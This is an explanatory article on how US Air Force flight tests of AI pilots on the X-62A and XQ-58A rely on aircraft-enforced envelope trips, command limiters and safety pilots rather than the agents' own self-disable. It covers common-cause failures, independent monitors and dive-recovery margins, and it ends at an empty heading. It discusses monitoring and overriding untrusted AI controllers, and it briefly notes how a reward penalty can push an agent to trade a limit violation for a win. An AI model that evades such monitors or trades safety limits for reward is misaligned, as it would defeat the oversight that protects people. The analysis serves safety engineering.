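# Why flight testers trust the aircraft's safety limits more than the autonomy's own

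## Who can stop an AI pilot during a flight test

A flight test is a planned flight that checks how an aircraft, or some new part of it, behaves. The team divides it into test points, which are short exercises under set conditions, and works within a cleared envelope, the range of speed, altitude, load factor and attitude (the aircraft's tilt in pitch and roll) in which the aircraft is approved to fly. In December 2022 the US Air Force began flight-testing AI software, usually called the autonomy, that decides how a fighter jet flies. The autonomy is often a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from many tuned numbers instead of rules written by an engineer. Its developers tune those numbers by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in a simulator with a score for good flying. An agent is one trained version of the autonomy, loaded for a given test.

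The host aircraft, which carries the agent, has its own flight computer and control laws, the equations that turn a request from a pilot or an autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. If a test point goes wrong, the host aircraft's computers can end it, the agent can switch itself off, or a person can step in, but flight testers do not rely on these three equally.

### Two test aircraft

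The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that belongs to the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The modified jet first flew in 1992, and the Air Force gave it its present name in 2021 while preparing it for autonomy tests, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025). In a later campaign, an agent aboard the jet flew 27 intercepts over eight flights against a real T-38, with live infrared sensor data, according to Military+Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*.

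The XQ-58A Valkyrie is an uncrewed jet from the American company Kratos. Machine-learning agents first flew it on 25 July 2023, in a three-hour sortie at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*. In *AI-enabled air vehicle accomplishes tactical testing*, King describes how the agents flew it against simulated opponents on 22 August.

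The laboratory's Autonomous Air Combat Operations team developed the XQ-58A's agents, and the team's algorithms had already flown on the X-62A. The main difference between the two aircraft is that the X-62A carries a safety pilot who can take control from the autonomy, while on the XQ-58A a remote pilot has that role.

### The path of a command

An agent on the XQ-58A issues three commands: load factor, roll rate and throttle. Load factor is lift divided by weight, given in g and written $N_z$ in flight-control papers. In straight and level flight it is 1 g. In a turn the wings tilt and part of their lift pulls the aircraft sideways, so they must produce more of it to hold the same height. For a steady level turn at bank angle $\phi$ and speed $V$,

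$$N_z = \frac{1}{\cos\phi}, \qquad \dot\psi = \frac{g}{V}\tan\phi,$$

where $\dot\psi$ is the rate at which the heading changes and $g$ is the acceleration of gravity. A bank of 60 degrees therefore needs 2 g, and at 200 metres per second it swings the nose round by just under 5 degrees each second. To fly that turn, an agent would command a roll rate until the wings reached 60 degrees, bring the roll rate back to zero, hold 2 g, and add throttle against the extra drag.

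A diagram of the XQ-58A's control loop in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* shows most clearly what happens to those commands next. Ryan Bowers, the lead test engineer for the flights, wrote the paper with John Thomas, who co-directs the Engineering Systems Lab at MIT. STPA stands for System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis that looks for unsafe control actions and why they might occur, including when no part has broken.

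To take control, the agent sends a request that the host flight computer must approve. The agent's three commands go to the same computer, where command limiters clip each one to a minimum and a maximum. If the upper limit were 4 g and the agent commanded 6 g, the rest of the system would receive 4 g. The flight computer then sets roll, pitch and throttle and moves the control surfaces.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage in more detail for the X-62A. A Lockheed Martin module called SACS (System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation) converts a load-factor command into a pitch-rate command. Lower layers of the aircraft's software then calculate how far the elevator, ailerons and rudder must move to achieve that pitch rate. Roll-rate commands go directly to those lower layers. In the paper's flights a human pilot made the original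 requests, but SACS also hosts agents on this aircraft.

The aircraft takes a moment to respond. Singletary and colleagues model the delay as

$$\dot N_z = \frac{u_z - N_z}{\tau_z},$$

where $u_z$ is the commanded load factor, $N_z$ the actual one, and $\tau_z$ a time constant. After one time constant the aircraft has closed about 63 per cent of the gap. This matters for safeguards because a command and the motion that follows it are different quantities. A limiter acts on the command. It can hold every request within bounds while the aircraft still drifts, over many seconds, towards a floor or a speed limit. Catching that takes a second kind of device, one that watches the measured state.

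On the XQ-58A, the flight computer sends the aircraft's state and data on the safety limits back to the agent. The agent combines these with information about other aircraft, real or simulated, to compute its next commands.

The agent in this loop never moves a control surface itself. All its commands pass through a computer that belongs to the host aircraft, and that computer can cut the agent off without any action by the agent. The division is organisational as well as technical. According to Bowers and Thomas, separate programmes developed the XQ-58A and its agents before anyone joined the two.

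Someone still has to fly the aircraft after the AI agent is cut off. On the XQ-58A, a scripted manoeuvre brings roll and pitch to zero, steadies the aircraft at its current speed and gives control to the remote pilot. The X-62A reverts to ordinary F-16 flight controls, and the safety pilot flies it.

### Three layers of protection

Bowers and Thomas sort the XQ-58A's protections into uncrewed air vehicle (UAV) mechanisms, autonomy mechanisms and test procedures. The table uses their groups and adds who carries out each protection.

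| Protection | What it does | Group | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope trips | Disable the agent if it exceeds speed or altitude limits | UAV mechanisms | Host flight computer |
| Command limiters | Clip each command to a minimum and a maximum | UAV mechanisms | Host flight computer |
| Simulation training | Teaches the agent to stay within limits | Autonomy mechanisms | The agent, by flying as it learned to |
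| Redundant envelope trips | Disable the agent from within if it exceeds limits | Autonomy mechanisms | The agent |
| Manual disable | Lets the remote pilot disable the agent at any time | Test procedures | Remote pilot, acting through the host flight computer |
| Abort limits | Require a manual disable if the aircraft exceeds any limit | Test procedures | The people running the test |
| Briefing items | Prepare the team for unsafe behaviour by the agent | Test procedures | The people running the test |

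An envelope trip, also called a safety trip or an auto-disable, automatically disconnects the autonomy when a measured quantity reaches a set limit. Envelope trips and command limiters are aircraft-enforced safeguards, which the host aircraft's computers carry out whatever the autonomy does. Simulation training and the agent's own trips are autonomy-enforced safeguards, because they protect the aircraft only if the autonomy's software works as intended.

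Training makes the agent less likely to fly out of bounds, but unlike the other items in the list, it cannot stop an agent that does so anyway, for example in a situation its simulator never produced. The self-disable can stop the agent, but the control diagram shows it as one of the agent's own outputs, alongside roll rate, load factor and throttle. An agent that sends bad values for those three may also fail to send the disable signal. Ordinary code wrapped around the neural network could perform the self-disable check more predictably than the network would, but that code would still be part of the software being tested.

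The self-disable also depends on the host flight computer, which passes the aircraft's state and limit data to the agent. If an airspeed reading is wrong at its source, the aircraft's trip and the agent's trip may both compare the same wrong number with their limits and fail to activate. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats two protections at once. The two trips therefore provide less protection than two fully independent ones would.

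People make up the remaining layer. In the XQ-58A's control structure, a test conductor coordinates the others by voice and can call an abort. An autonomy operator oversees the agent, and the remote pilot can turn autonomy mode on or off and fly the aircraft by hand. A chase pilot accompanies the XQ-58A in a crewed aircraft. During a sortie, control passes from a human to a conventional autopilot to the agent and back, according to a paper abstract in MIT AeroAstro's *"Safety implications of autonomous vehicles" wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*.

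Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out AI* (2023), based on a visit to Edwards, describes how autonomous flight starts and stops on the X-62A. The pilot first brings the jet to the right altitude and speed and engages a system that simulates an aircraft's handling. The person in the front seat then loads an agent from a tablet, and a button press starts autonomous flight. The safety pilot in the back seat can shut off all of these systems at any moment.

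A manual stop, like the aircraft's own trips, does not depend on the agent. But a person has to notice the problem, decide to intervene and act. On an uncrewed aircraft, the command must also travel over a data link, and the flight computer must carry it out.

### What a test may depend on

Flight testers allow the safety of a test to depend on safeguards that the aircraft enforces. They treat safeguards that the autonomy enforces only as a backup, because the autonomy's behaviour is in question.

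Bowers and Thomas imply this rule in how their slides arrange the layers, though they don't state it. They call the aircraft's trips "envelope trips" and the agent's "redundant envelope trips". The word "redundant" is weaker evidence than it looks, since engineers also call two equal hydraulic systems redundant, but Bowers and Thomas apply it only to the agent's trips.

The hazard analysis treats the agent as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and examines whether the protections around it can handle every situation. An analyst who assumes this can't rely on the agent's training or its ability to disable itself, because an agent that could do anything could also ignore its training and stay switched on. Safety therefore has to come from the aircraft and the people.

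Chris Cotting, the Test Pilot School's director of research, told Breaking Defense that the X-62A's simulation system and SACS are "completely independent of the flight control system". Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* (2022) calls reliance on the jet's unmodified safety systems an "ultimate risk mitigator". Calspan is a contractor on the aircraft and has an interest in praising it, but its claim is consistent with the school's decision, reported by The Air Current, to leave the jet's long-proven safety trips unchanged when machine learning was added. The U.S. Air Force gives "lack of independent control" as one reason machine learning was historically off limits in flight. For small drones, Ancel (2022) likewise describes safety monitoring as the job of an independent monitor that is simpler and less likely to fail than the system it watches.

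The rule forbids approving a test that would be unsafe without the autonomy's own safeguards, but those safeguards are still useful. Each safety trip interrupts a test point, which the team then has to set up again or give up, so an agent that has learned to stay inside the limits gets more flying done. Singletary and colleagues make a related complaint that conservative trips can keep an autonomous system from reaching its goals at all. A working self-disable also gives the team one more chance to stop the autonomy if the aircraft's trip fails.

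It also gives no assurance that the aircraft's safeguards are good enough. Bowers and Thomas judged the XQ-58A's three layers "effective but imperfect", and some of the gaps they found were in the aircraft's own mechanisms. A limit set in the wrong place offers no protection, even if the aircraft enforces it independently of the agent.

The safety pilot's reliability in stopping the AI is harder to assess. The pilot is independent of the autonomy and, on the X-62A, sits a few feet from the controls. Yet according to the U.S. Air Force, the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the jet's AI dogfights. This reflects well on the agents and the test design, but it is weak evidence of how well a person would do as the last protection left, when a fast jet is near a limit and there is little time to decide.

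## Why a system under test is not trusted to police itself

An agent's ability to disable itself is as hard to judge as the safety pilot's switch, because flights that go well never call on either. It also has weaknesses that a pilot does not share. The argument for treating it only as a backup has five premises:

1. A safeguard has work to do only when the agent has already erred, so what counts is how often it fails on those occasions.
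2. An agent and its self-check may share sensors, a state estimate, a processor and code, so one fault can defeat both.
3. Training an agent to respect a limit makes violations rarer in simulation but enforces nothing in flight.
4. Developers replace agents often, so evidence about one version's self-check may not hold for the next, while the aircraft's logic stays the same.
5. Engineers can verify a small, fixed monitor more fully than a neural network.

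The points about agent error and shared faults apply to any machine that checks itself. The other points depend on how teams currently build learned agents and could weaken if methods improve.

### The failure rate that counts

Suppose an agent flies 1,000 test points and makes a dangerous error on 10 of them. Suppose also that its self-disable is out of order on 10 of the 1,000, a failure rate of 1 per cent. If the two kinds of failure have nothing to do with each other, they will rarely coincide: the expected number of test points with both is 0.1. But if they have causes in common, they might coincide on five. The self-disable would still have an overall failure rate of 1 per cent, yet it would fail half the time when the team needed it. With $F$ for a failure of the self-disable and $E$ for an error by the agent,

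$$P(F) = 0.01, \qquad P(F \mid E) = \frac{P(F \text{ and } E)}{P(E)} = \frac{0.005}{0.01} = 0.5.$$

These numbers are invented, and Bowers and Thomas give no failure rate of either kind for the XQ-58A. Measuring the second rate would be slow, because testers can see whether the self-disable works only when the agent errs, and a better agent errs less often. Even if the self-disable worked in ten out of ten real errors, its failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

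A team can get more data on the ground by feeding the agent's self-disable function false readings outside the limits. This tests whether the function reacts to a bad reading, but not whether it still reacts when the agent's software has malfunctioned, which is the case in doubt.

The same conditional rate is the right measure for the aircraft's trip. The trip has the advantage only because an error inside the agent has fewer ways to affect it.

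### One fault, two failures

The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), a set of common rules for American test ranges, requires designers of flight-termination equipment to plan for some of the ways software faults spread. These include a single flipped bit in memory, a corrupted configuration file, a flood of random data, and an input buffer that stops refreshing, so that the processor keeps reading the same old value.

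A stale altitude buffer can make an agent and its self-check fail together. If the buffer freezes as the aircraft dives through 3,000 metres, the agent keeps diving because it still reads that altitude. The self-check compares the same stale value with the altitude floor, so it detects no problem. If the aircraft's safety trip reads the altimeter through a separate path, it gets the true altitude and disconnects the agent. If the altimeter itself is faulty, the trip fails too.

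A short calculation gives a sense of what such sharing costs. Its numbers are illustrative and describe no real aircraft. Let two protections, say the aircraft's trip and the agent's self-disable, each fail with probability $p = 0.01$ when the agent errs. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability $p^2 = 0.0001$, or once in 10,000 errors. Now let a share $b = 0.1$ of each protection's failures come from a common cause that defeats both. The probability that both fail becomes about

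$$bp + \big((1-b)\,p\big)^2 = 0.001 + 0.000081 \approx 0.00108,$$

which is roughly eleven times worse. The term $bp$ is the common fault, and the squared term is two separate failures that happen to coincide. The common fault accounts for more than nine-tenths of the total, and even a small shared fraction matters:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Probability that both protections fail | Compared with independent protections |
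|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | Same |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 2 times worse |
| 0.1 | 0.00108 | 11 times worse |
| 0.5 | 0.00503 | 50 times worse |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 times worse |

Improving each protection also helps less when the two can fail together. If engineers cut $p$ from 0.01 to 0.001, an independent pair becomes 100 times safer, but a pair with a tenth of its failures in common becomes only about eleven times safer. To do better, the engineers have to find what the two protections share and separate it.

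The calculation also supports keeping the self-disable, because with a tenth of failures in common, the pair fails about nine times less often than the aircraft's trip would alone. The model's weak point is $b$, which isn't listed on any data sheet. Engineers have to estimate it by tracing which sensors, power supplies, processors and code two protections share. An agent usually shares far more of these with its own self-check than with the aircraft's trip.

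### Training is not enforcement

ASDNews' *AFRL AI Agents Successfully Pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie Uncrewed* (2023) reports that the algorithms in the XQ-58A's AI agents matured over millions of hours of high-fidelity simulation, followed by sorties on the X-62A, ground tests and hardware-in-the-loop events, in which software runs with real aircraft equipment in simulated flight.

A common way to teach an agent a limit is to take points off its score for each violation. Training then adjusts the network's numbers to raise an average of the form

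$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \left(r_t - \lambda c_t\right)\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for good flying at step $t$, $c_t$ is 1 if the aircraft is outside a limit and 0 if it is inside, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over simulated flights. Senczyszyn (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process*, puts the design of these reward and cost functions, together with the safety requirements, in the stage just before training.

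A high average score can include rare violations. If a brief excursion below the floor loses 100 points but wins a simulated dogfight worth 150, training pushes the agent towards the excursion. A larger penalty makes this less likely, but it can also make the agent so cautious that it flies the rest of the task badly. The penalty also exists only during training. The software that flies contains the tuned numbers but has no step that compares the altitude with the floor and prevents the aircraft from going lower, whereas a safety trip makes that comparison throughout the flight.

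Long simulation is good evidence about simulated flight. If an agent flew a million hours in a simulator without a violation, we could be 95 per cent confident that its true violation rate there was below about three per million hours. That figure applies to real flight only if the simulator matches the real aircraft, its sensors and the weather in every respect that affects the agent's choices. Bowers and Thomas list the move from simulation to real life among their safety concerns. Earlier sorties and hardware-in-the-loop runs reduce this uncertainty, but they cover far fewer hours than the simulator.

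This objection applies only to training. A self-disable compares a reading with a limit and acts on the result, so it does enforce the limit.

### When the agent changes

In Senczyszyn's process, every algorithm's trained agent goes through evaluation, validation and approval before integration into a vehicle. Use in the field then generates new requirements. A team that retrains its agent between flights therefore faces the same questions each time. The safety trips on the X-62A, by contrast, date from the late 1990s, according to The Air Current.

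Retraining can change every weight in a neural network. Two versions with the same average score may behave differently near a limit, because few of the simulated flights behind that score came close to it. If the network decides when to disable itself, the team has to test that decision again in each version. Most of the old evidence still applies when unchanged, ordinary code makes the decision, but a new version of the network may bring that code into conditions earlier versions never reached, or use so much of a shared processor that the check runs late.

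Frequent replacement of the agent is a weaker argument against putting a self-disable in a separate, frozen module than against building it into the agent. The Range Commanders Council requires any modification to approved termination software to go through the same validation as the original, first by independent reviewers and then by the range's safety office. If a team applied that rule to an agent with a built-in safeguard, it would have to repeat the process after every retraining.

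Old, fixed logic can also be wrong for a new use. The council warns that termination equipment certified for one vehicle and environment may not be fit for another vehicle, or even a different position in the same one. The aircraft's trips call for similar caution. Years of flights with human pilots are good evidence that a trip does what its designers intended, but an agent may approach a limit faster, or from a more unusual attitude, than those pilots did.

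### Why a simple monitor is easier to check

Run-time assurance means monitoring an untrusted controller in operation and overriding it when safety requires. *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management* (Ancel, Young and colleagues) gives NASA's two conditions for it: the monitor must be independent of the system it monitors, and it must be simpler and better assured, meaning that engineers have stronger evidence that it works. The monitored system in the paper was an off-the-shelf drone autopilot with no neural network, so the conditions are not specific to AI.

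A self-check inside the agent's software fails the independence condition. If the check's code was reviewed no more strictly than the rest of the agent, it also fails the assurance condition. An altitude trip in the host flight computer easily meets the assurance condition but only partly meets the independence condition, since it may share an altimeter with the agent.

Engineers can test an altitude trip far more completely than a neural network. The trip makes one comparison. In an afternoon, an engineer can cover most of what can happen by testing it just above, at and just below the floor, then with missing, frozen and impossible readings. A neural network with 20 inputs, each limited to ten values, has $10^{20}$ possible input combinations. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about three million years. This example is also illustrative, and it somewhat overstates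 the difficulty, because mathematicians can prove some properties of a network without trying every input. But Neogi, Young and Dill, in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, argue that traditional assurance techniques cannot cope with the complexity and unpredictability of increasingly autonomous aircraft, so they turn to monitoring in flight.

Neogi and colleagues set out a longer list of conditions. Engineers must be able to:

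- state clearly the safety property they want to monitor;
- build a monitor that is independent and interferes as little as possible;
- show that it monitors the property correctly;
- assure the monitor and the architecture around it by conventional means;
- hold the monitor to a higher level of assurance than the system it watches.

They add that a monitor must trigger a safe action when it detects a violation, and that this action must meet the assurance level required of the function being monitored. Together, the monitor and the action must always keep the system in a safe state or return it to one. For example, even a reliable altitude trip doesn't protect the aircraft if the manoeuvre it triggers flies the aircraft into the ground.

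The premise applies only to properties that can be stated clearly. A small monitor can enforce "stay above 1,500 metres", which is easy to write down and check, but it can't enforce "do not surprise the pilot of the other aircraft", which is hard to define or check. A team can add rules to cover more hazards, but each one makes the monitor more complex and reduces its advantage over the agent.

### The precedent from missile ranges

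Range safety, which protects people from missiles, rockets and drones that go astray in tests, separated safety from guidance before learned agents began flying fighters. Its main tool is the flight termination system, which ends a flight by cutting thrust, breaking up the vehicle or putting it into an uncontrolled descent. The Range Commanders Council requires this system to work independently of every other system on the vehicle and to keep working when they fail. The termination system's main power sources must be separate from the vehicle's. With a few exceptions, such as the failure of an antenna, no single failure within the termination system may disable it.

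The council also requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence. To demonstrate that by testing alone, engineers would need about 3,000 activations in a row without a failure. The council instead accepts compliance with its design rules, tests of each component and checks of the whole system before flight. That approach works only for equipment with a fixed design and parts that engineers can examine one by one, so it is poorly suited to a newly trained neural network.

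The council's standard solution for remotely piloted vehicles with an onboard autopilot has a primary and a secondary way to end the flight. The primary is an independent termination system, and the secondary uses the ordinary command link that operators use to fly the vehicle. The secondary system must be unable to override the primary one or cause it to fail. A range may approve a different arrangement if it meets the underlying requirement. This is the closest parallel to the flight testers' ranking, in which the agent's ability to disable itself may serve as an extra safeguard, but the test cannot depend on it.

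The separation also covers people. Range safety staff control the termination system during a test, unless the range grants a waiver, and the team whose vehicle is flying may not activate it without their approval. For rocket launches, the federal regulation *14 CFR § 417.307* (2012) applied the principle to data by requiring a tracking source independent of the guidance system to validate a rocket's guidance data before anyone could use it in a decision to terminate the flight.

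The parallel is imperfect because a termination system protects people on the ground and may destroy the vehicle to do so, whereas an envelope trip is meant to save the aircraft and return it to a pilot. The range standard is also stricter. A trip that runs inside the host flight computer stops working if that computer fails, so it could not by itself meet the council's independence rule. The precedent supports separating safety from the system under test, but it gives no reason to think every aircraft-enforced safeguard is separate enough.

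### What the agent could add

The agent's software may have information that the aircraft's trips lack. In Bowers and Thomas's control diagram, the XQ-58A's auto-disable receives airspeed, altitude, load factor and attitude, which describe only the present. An agent that plans ahead would also have a record of its next manoeuvre, and some networks can estimate how reliable their own outputs are. A self-check that used this information could act before the aircraft neared any limit.

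Suppose an aircraft is diving at 100 metres per second and needs 500 metres to pull out. A trip based on the aircraft's present state must activate at least 500 metres above the floor. If the agent plans to steepen the dive, a check on that plan could stop the test several seconds earlier and hundreds of metres higher. A check on the agent's confidence could end a test point even at normal speed and altitude, because the agent had entered a situation unlike its training.

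A team that ignored the agent's plan and confidence estimate would lose some safety, but both come from the software under test. An agent working from a false altitude will produce a plan that is safe for that altitude. A network can also give a high confidence score to an input unlike anything in its training, which is when a warning would be most useful. Some agents have no explicit plan to inspect, because the network turns each observation directly into the next command. On the XQ-58A, the agent's signals to the host computer include no plan or confidence estimate.

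A team can still use such information safely if the agent can stop a test early but can never delay or cancel the aircraft's trip. With two independent protections that each fail once in 100 errors, the aircraft is unprotected only when both fail, once in 10,000 errors. If the trip needed the agent's agreement, a failure of either one would leave the aircraft unprotected. That would happen about once in 50 errors, twice as often as with the trip alone.

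Under this arrangement, a false alarm from the agent usually just wastes a test point. But it can be dangerous if it disconnects the agent at a bad moment, since Neogi and colleagues point out that a sudden switch between controllers can itself create a hazard. If the team assumes the agent will probably stop first and moves the aircraft's trip limit closer to the danger, the test depends on the agent's judgement and the benefit disappears.

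The agent's own check may sometimes be the only automatic one. The XQ-58A's agent receives information about other aircraft, while the inputs to the auto-disable describe only the XQ-58A itself. A self-check could therefore react to an approaching aircraft when the envelope trips could not. That makes the self-check more useful but no more trustworthy, so the team still needs a person or an independent monitor to guard against a collision.

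### When the ranking would reverse

Suppose the agent's developers moved its self-check to a separate processor with its own power supply and its own airspeed and altitude sensors, then froze the code and had an outside team verify it. Suppose also that the aircraft's trip was new, had little testing and took its altitude from the agent's state estimate. A sensible test team would then rely on the developers' check and treat the aircraft's trip as the backup.

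The Range Commanders Council makes a similar allowance for equipment that arms a termination system after launch. Its standard solution bars signals from the guidance computer if a failure there could prevent arming, unless the computer meets the same qualification standard as the termination system and is subject to the same change controls. Guidance equipment is excluded because its builders have not normally shown that it meets that standard.

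A safety check moved to a processor separate from the agent's would no longer be autonomy-enforced, because it would keep working if the agent's software crashed. It would be aircraft-enforced if the new processor belonged to the host aircraft, and an independent monitor otherwise, regardless of who wrote the code. But if the check still relied on the agent to report the aircraft's altitude or next manoeuvre, a wrong report could defeat it.

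A safeguard can be called "autonomous" and still be separate from the system it guards against. *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2026) describes a flight on 13 September 2025 in which a NASA aircraft carried an autonomous flight termination system intended for missiles. The unit determines when to end a flight with no person in the loop, but it follows rules that engineers load beforehand, such as a boundary in GPS coordinates and a limit on how long the GPS signal may be lost. On a missile, it would be separate from the guidance system.

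Agte and colleagues report that when the NASA crew deliberately flew across virtual boundaries, the termination unit issued the correct command each time. It also responded correctly to a simulated loss of GPS. One successful flight, reported by people with a stake in the technology, is modest evidence of reliability. The termination unit was the system under test on that flight, and because a crewed aircraft stood in for the missile, nobody's safety had to depend on the unit's decisions.

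## How the aircraft takes control away at a limit

If an agent flies the X-62A towards a limit, the crew depend on the aircraft's safety trips to disconnect the agent automatically, early enough for the safety pilot to recover the jet.

The trips date from the late 1990s, long before the agents. The Test Pilot School has used the jet to evaluate flight control schemes for more than two decades, The Air Current reports, so the trips were originally meant to catch badly behaved control laws written by people. The school kept them unchanged when the jet was upgraded in 2022 to run machine-learning agents.

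### From the limit to the safety pilot

An agent flies the X-62A through the jet's simulation system. Calspan (2022) explains that this system runs alongside the original flight control computer. The F-16's own controls are therefore still available when the experimental side has to be disengaged.

The Air Current gives the sequence of a trip in outline. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, supply more of the mechanism. They analysed a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly either the X-62A or a similarly equipped Learjet into formation with another aircraft. Their control diagram divides the trip system into a monitor, which compares the aircraft's state with the limits, and a selector, which passes on either the agent's commands or the pilot's. Put together, the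 two accounts give these steps:

1. The monitor checks more than 200 limits while the agent flies.
2. A measured value reaches one of them.
3. The monitor signals the selector, which stops passing on the agent's commands.
4. The jet reverts to ordinary F-16 flight controls, and the trip system steadies it.
5. The safety pilot flies the aircraft.

None of these steps needs anything from the agent, and the selector ignores any commands it goes on sending.

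Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, experienced the sequence as a safety pilot in Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that put agents into dogfights with human pilots. He told The Air Current that after a trip, "things still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better". He called the experience disconcerting but said the trips protect the airplane very well.

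The safety pilot can also start the sequence by hand. In Hobbs and colleagues' diagram, the pilot's switch sends its signal through the same monitor and selector as an automatic trip, so a fault in either part could disable both ways of stopping the agent. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, describes the pilots' ability to disengage the AI as independent. It is independent of the agent but, in that diagram, not of the automatic trip.

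Hobbs and colleagues deal with this by requiring the monitor to hand control to the pilot if it develops a fault, and the selector to do the same if it has a fault or stops receiving commands. They also suggest two to four redundant paths for the pilot's signal. These requirements were for a test that existed only on paper, so they show what the analysts thought such a system needs but don't confirm how the X-62A's wiring works.

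For the last step to work, the pilot also has to know that the monitor has handed over control. If the cockpit display still shows the agent flying, the pilot may leave the controls alone and nobody will be flying the jet. Hobbs and colleagues list this as a separate hazard.

### What the limits cover

The table groups the quantities that Hobbs and colleagues give as examples of what such a system may monitor.

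| Kind of limit | Examples | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Control surfaces | Position and rate of movement of the elevator, ailerons and rudder | A violent command appears here before the aircraft has fully responded |
| Airflow | Angle of attack (the angle at which air meets the wing) and sideslip (how far the air comes from one side) | Too much of either can lead to loss of control |
| Loads | Load factor, sideways load, structural limits | Excess load can damage the jet or injure the crew |
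| Speed and attitude | Airspeed, roll angle, roll rate, yaw | The aircraft may become hard to recover |

Every item on the list concerns the aircraft's own motion or structure. The list leaves out the positions of other aircraft, the edge of the test range, and altitude. In Have Leash, separate software would handle the first two, with the safety pilot as backup, and the planners would keep the jet clear of the ground by choosing a minimum altitude beforehand. The XQ-58A instead has altitude trips with fixed limits, which also appear in its hazard analysis.

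Developers can build the trip limits into training as well. Hobbs and colleagues propose ending a simulated flight whenever the agent reaches a limit. The agent then earns no further reward from that flight, so training pushes it away from the limits.

### How far inside the danger a trip must act

The Air Current says a trip happens when the aircraft approaches a limit, while Hobbs and colleagues say it happens when the aircraft violates one. Both can be right because the simulation system confines experiments to an envelope smaller than the F-16's own. An aircraft that crosses the edge of the smaller envelope has violated that limit but is only approaching the F-16's. Crossing that edge disconnects the agent, and the safety pilot has the space between the two limits to recover in.

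The margin the pilot needs depends on how far the aircraft keeps moving the wrong way after the trip. For load factor, this overshoot is small. If load factor is rising at 5 g per second when it passes the trip limit, and disconnecting the agent takes a tenth of a second, it overshoots by 0.5 g. A trip that protects a 9 g limit therefore has to act at 8.5 g or below.

Altitude is much less forgiving. Take a jet diving at speed $V$ and angle $\theta$. After the trip it carries on down the same line for a delay $t_d$, and then it pulls up at a load factor $n$ until it is level. The height it loses is about

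$$\Delta h \approx V\sin\theta\; t_d + \frac{V^2(1-\cos\theta)}{g(n-1)}.$$

The first term is the descent rate multiplied by the delay. The second comes from the curve of the pull-up. In a 4 g pull-up, roughly 1 g holds up the aircraft's weight and the other 3 g bend its path into an arc of radius $V^2/(g(n-1))$. At 200 metres per second that radius is 1,359 metres. An aircraft that enters the arc at angle $\theta$ drops by the radius times $(1-\cos\theta)$ before it levels out.

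With a one-second delay, the totals are as follows. The numbers are illustrative and are not limits from the X-62A.

| Dive angle | Lost during the delay | Lost in the pull-up | Total height lost | Time from trip to level flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 52 m | 46 m | 98 m | 2.8 s |
| 30° | 100 m | 182 m | 282 m | 4.6 s |
| 60° | 173 m | 680 m | 853 m | 8.1 s |
| 90° | 200 m | 1,359 m | 1,559 m | 11.7 s |

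Doubling the dive angle from 30 to 60 degrees triples the height lost. The last column also explains Gray's description, since in a 30-degree dive the altimeter reading would keep falling for more than four seconds after a trip that had worked perfectly.

The formula simplifies the pull-up. Singletary and colleagues use a flight model in which, with the wings level, the nose rises at a rate of $(g/V)(N_z-\cos\theta)$. If speed and load factor stay constant, integrating that gives a height loss of

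$$\frac{V^2}{g}\ln\frac{n-\cos\theta}{n-1},$$

which comes to 178 metres at 30 degrees and 629 at 60. The simpler version therefore errs on the safe side, by 4 metres and 51 metres. Speed pulls the other way, because a diving jet may accelerate. At 220 metres per second, a 30-degree dive costs 330 metres instead of 282.

If the test team wants the jet never to go below 1,500 metres, a trip that covers a 30-degree dive has to act at 1,782 metres. If the agent dives at 60 degrees instead, the same trip lets the jet go 571 metres below the floor. Raising the trip to 2,353 metres fixes that, but it also disconnects an agent flying straight and level at 2,000 metres, which is in no danger. A trip that reads only altitude acts at the same altitude for every dive, so the engineers have to set it for the worst dive they allow and accept the lost airspace.

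Engineers could instead restrict the dive with a second trip on the jet's attitude. Setting that trip at 30 degrees doesn't quite guarantee a 30-degree dive, because an agent pushing the nose down at about minus 0.9 g steepens the dive by 5 degrees every second. If both trips trigger at the same moment, the jet will be at 35 degrees by the end of the one-second delay, and it will lose about 353 metres. The altitude trip needs another 71 metres of room to allow for those extra 5 degrees, so engineers can't set the two limits separately.

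Recovery from a dive also depends on bank angle. In Singletary and colleagues' model, the part of the load factor that raises the nose is $N_z\cos\phi$, where $\phi$ is the bank angle. When the aircraft is upside down, $\cos\phi$ is −1 and pulling steepens the dive, so the pilot must roll upright first. If that takes two seconds in a 30-degree dive, the aircraft loses another 200 metres of height.

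A more capable trip could calculate the height needed to recover from the current speed, dive angle and bank, and act only when the jet was about to run out of it. The automatic ground collision avoidance system, which Singletary and colleagues describe, works this way. It compares the aircraft's path with the terrain, and if it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. This lets the jet use airspace that a fixed limit closes off unnecessarily, but it adds more inputs that can be wrong and more logic to check.

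The one-second delay is probably the most optimistic assumption in the example. On the X-62A, the trip steadies the jet, and then the safety pilot has to fly it. If the pilot needs three seconds to understand the situation and start pulling up, the jet loses about 1,200 metres in a 60-degree dive. The team has to allow for that loss when it sets the limit.

### What "low risk" means

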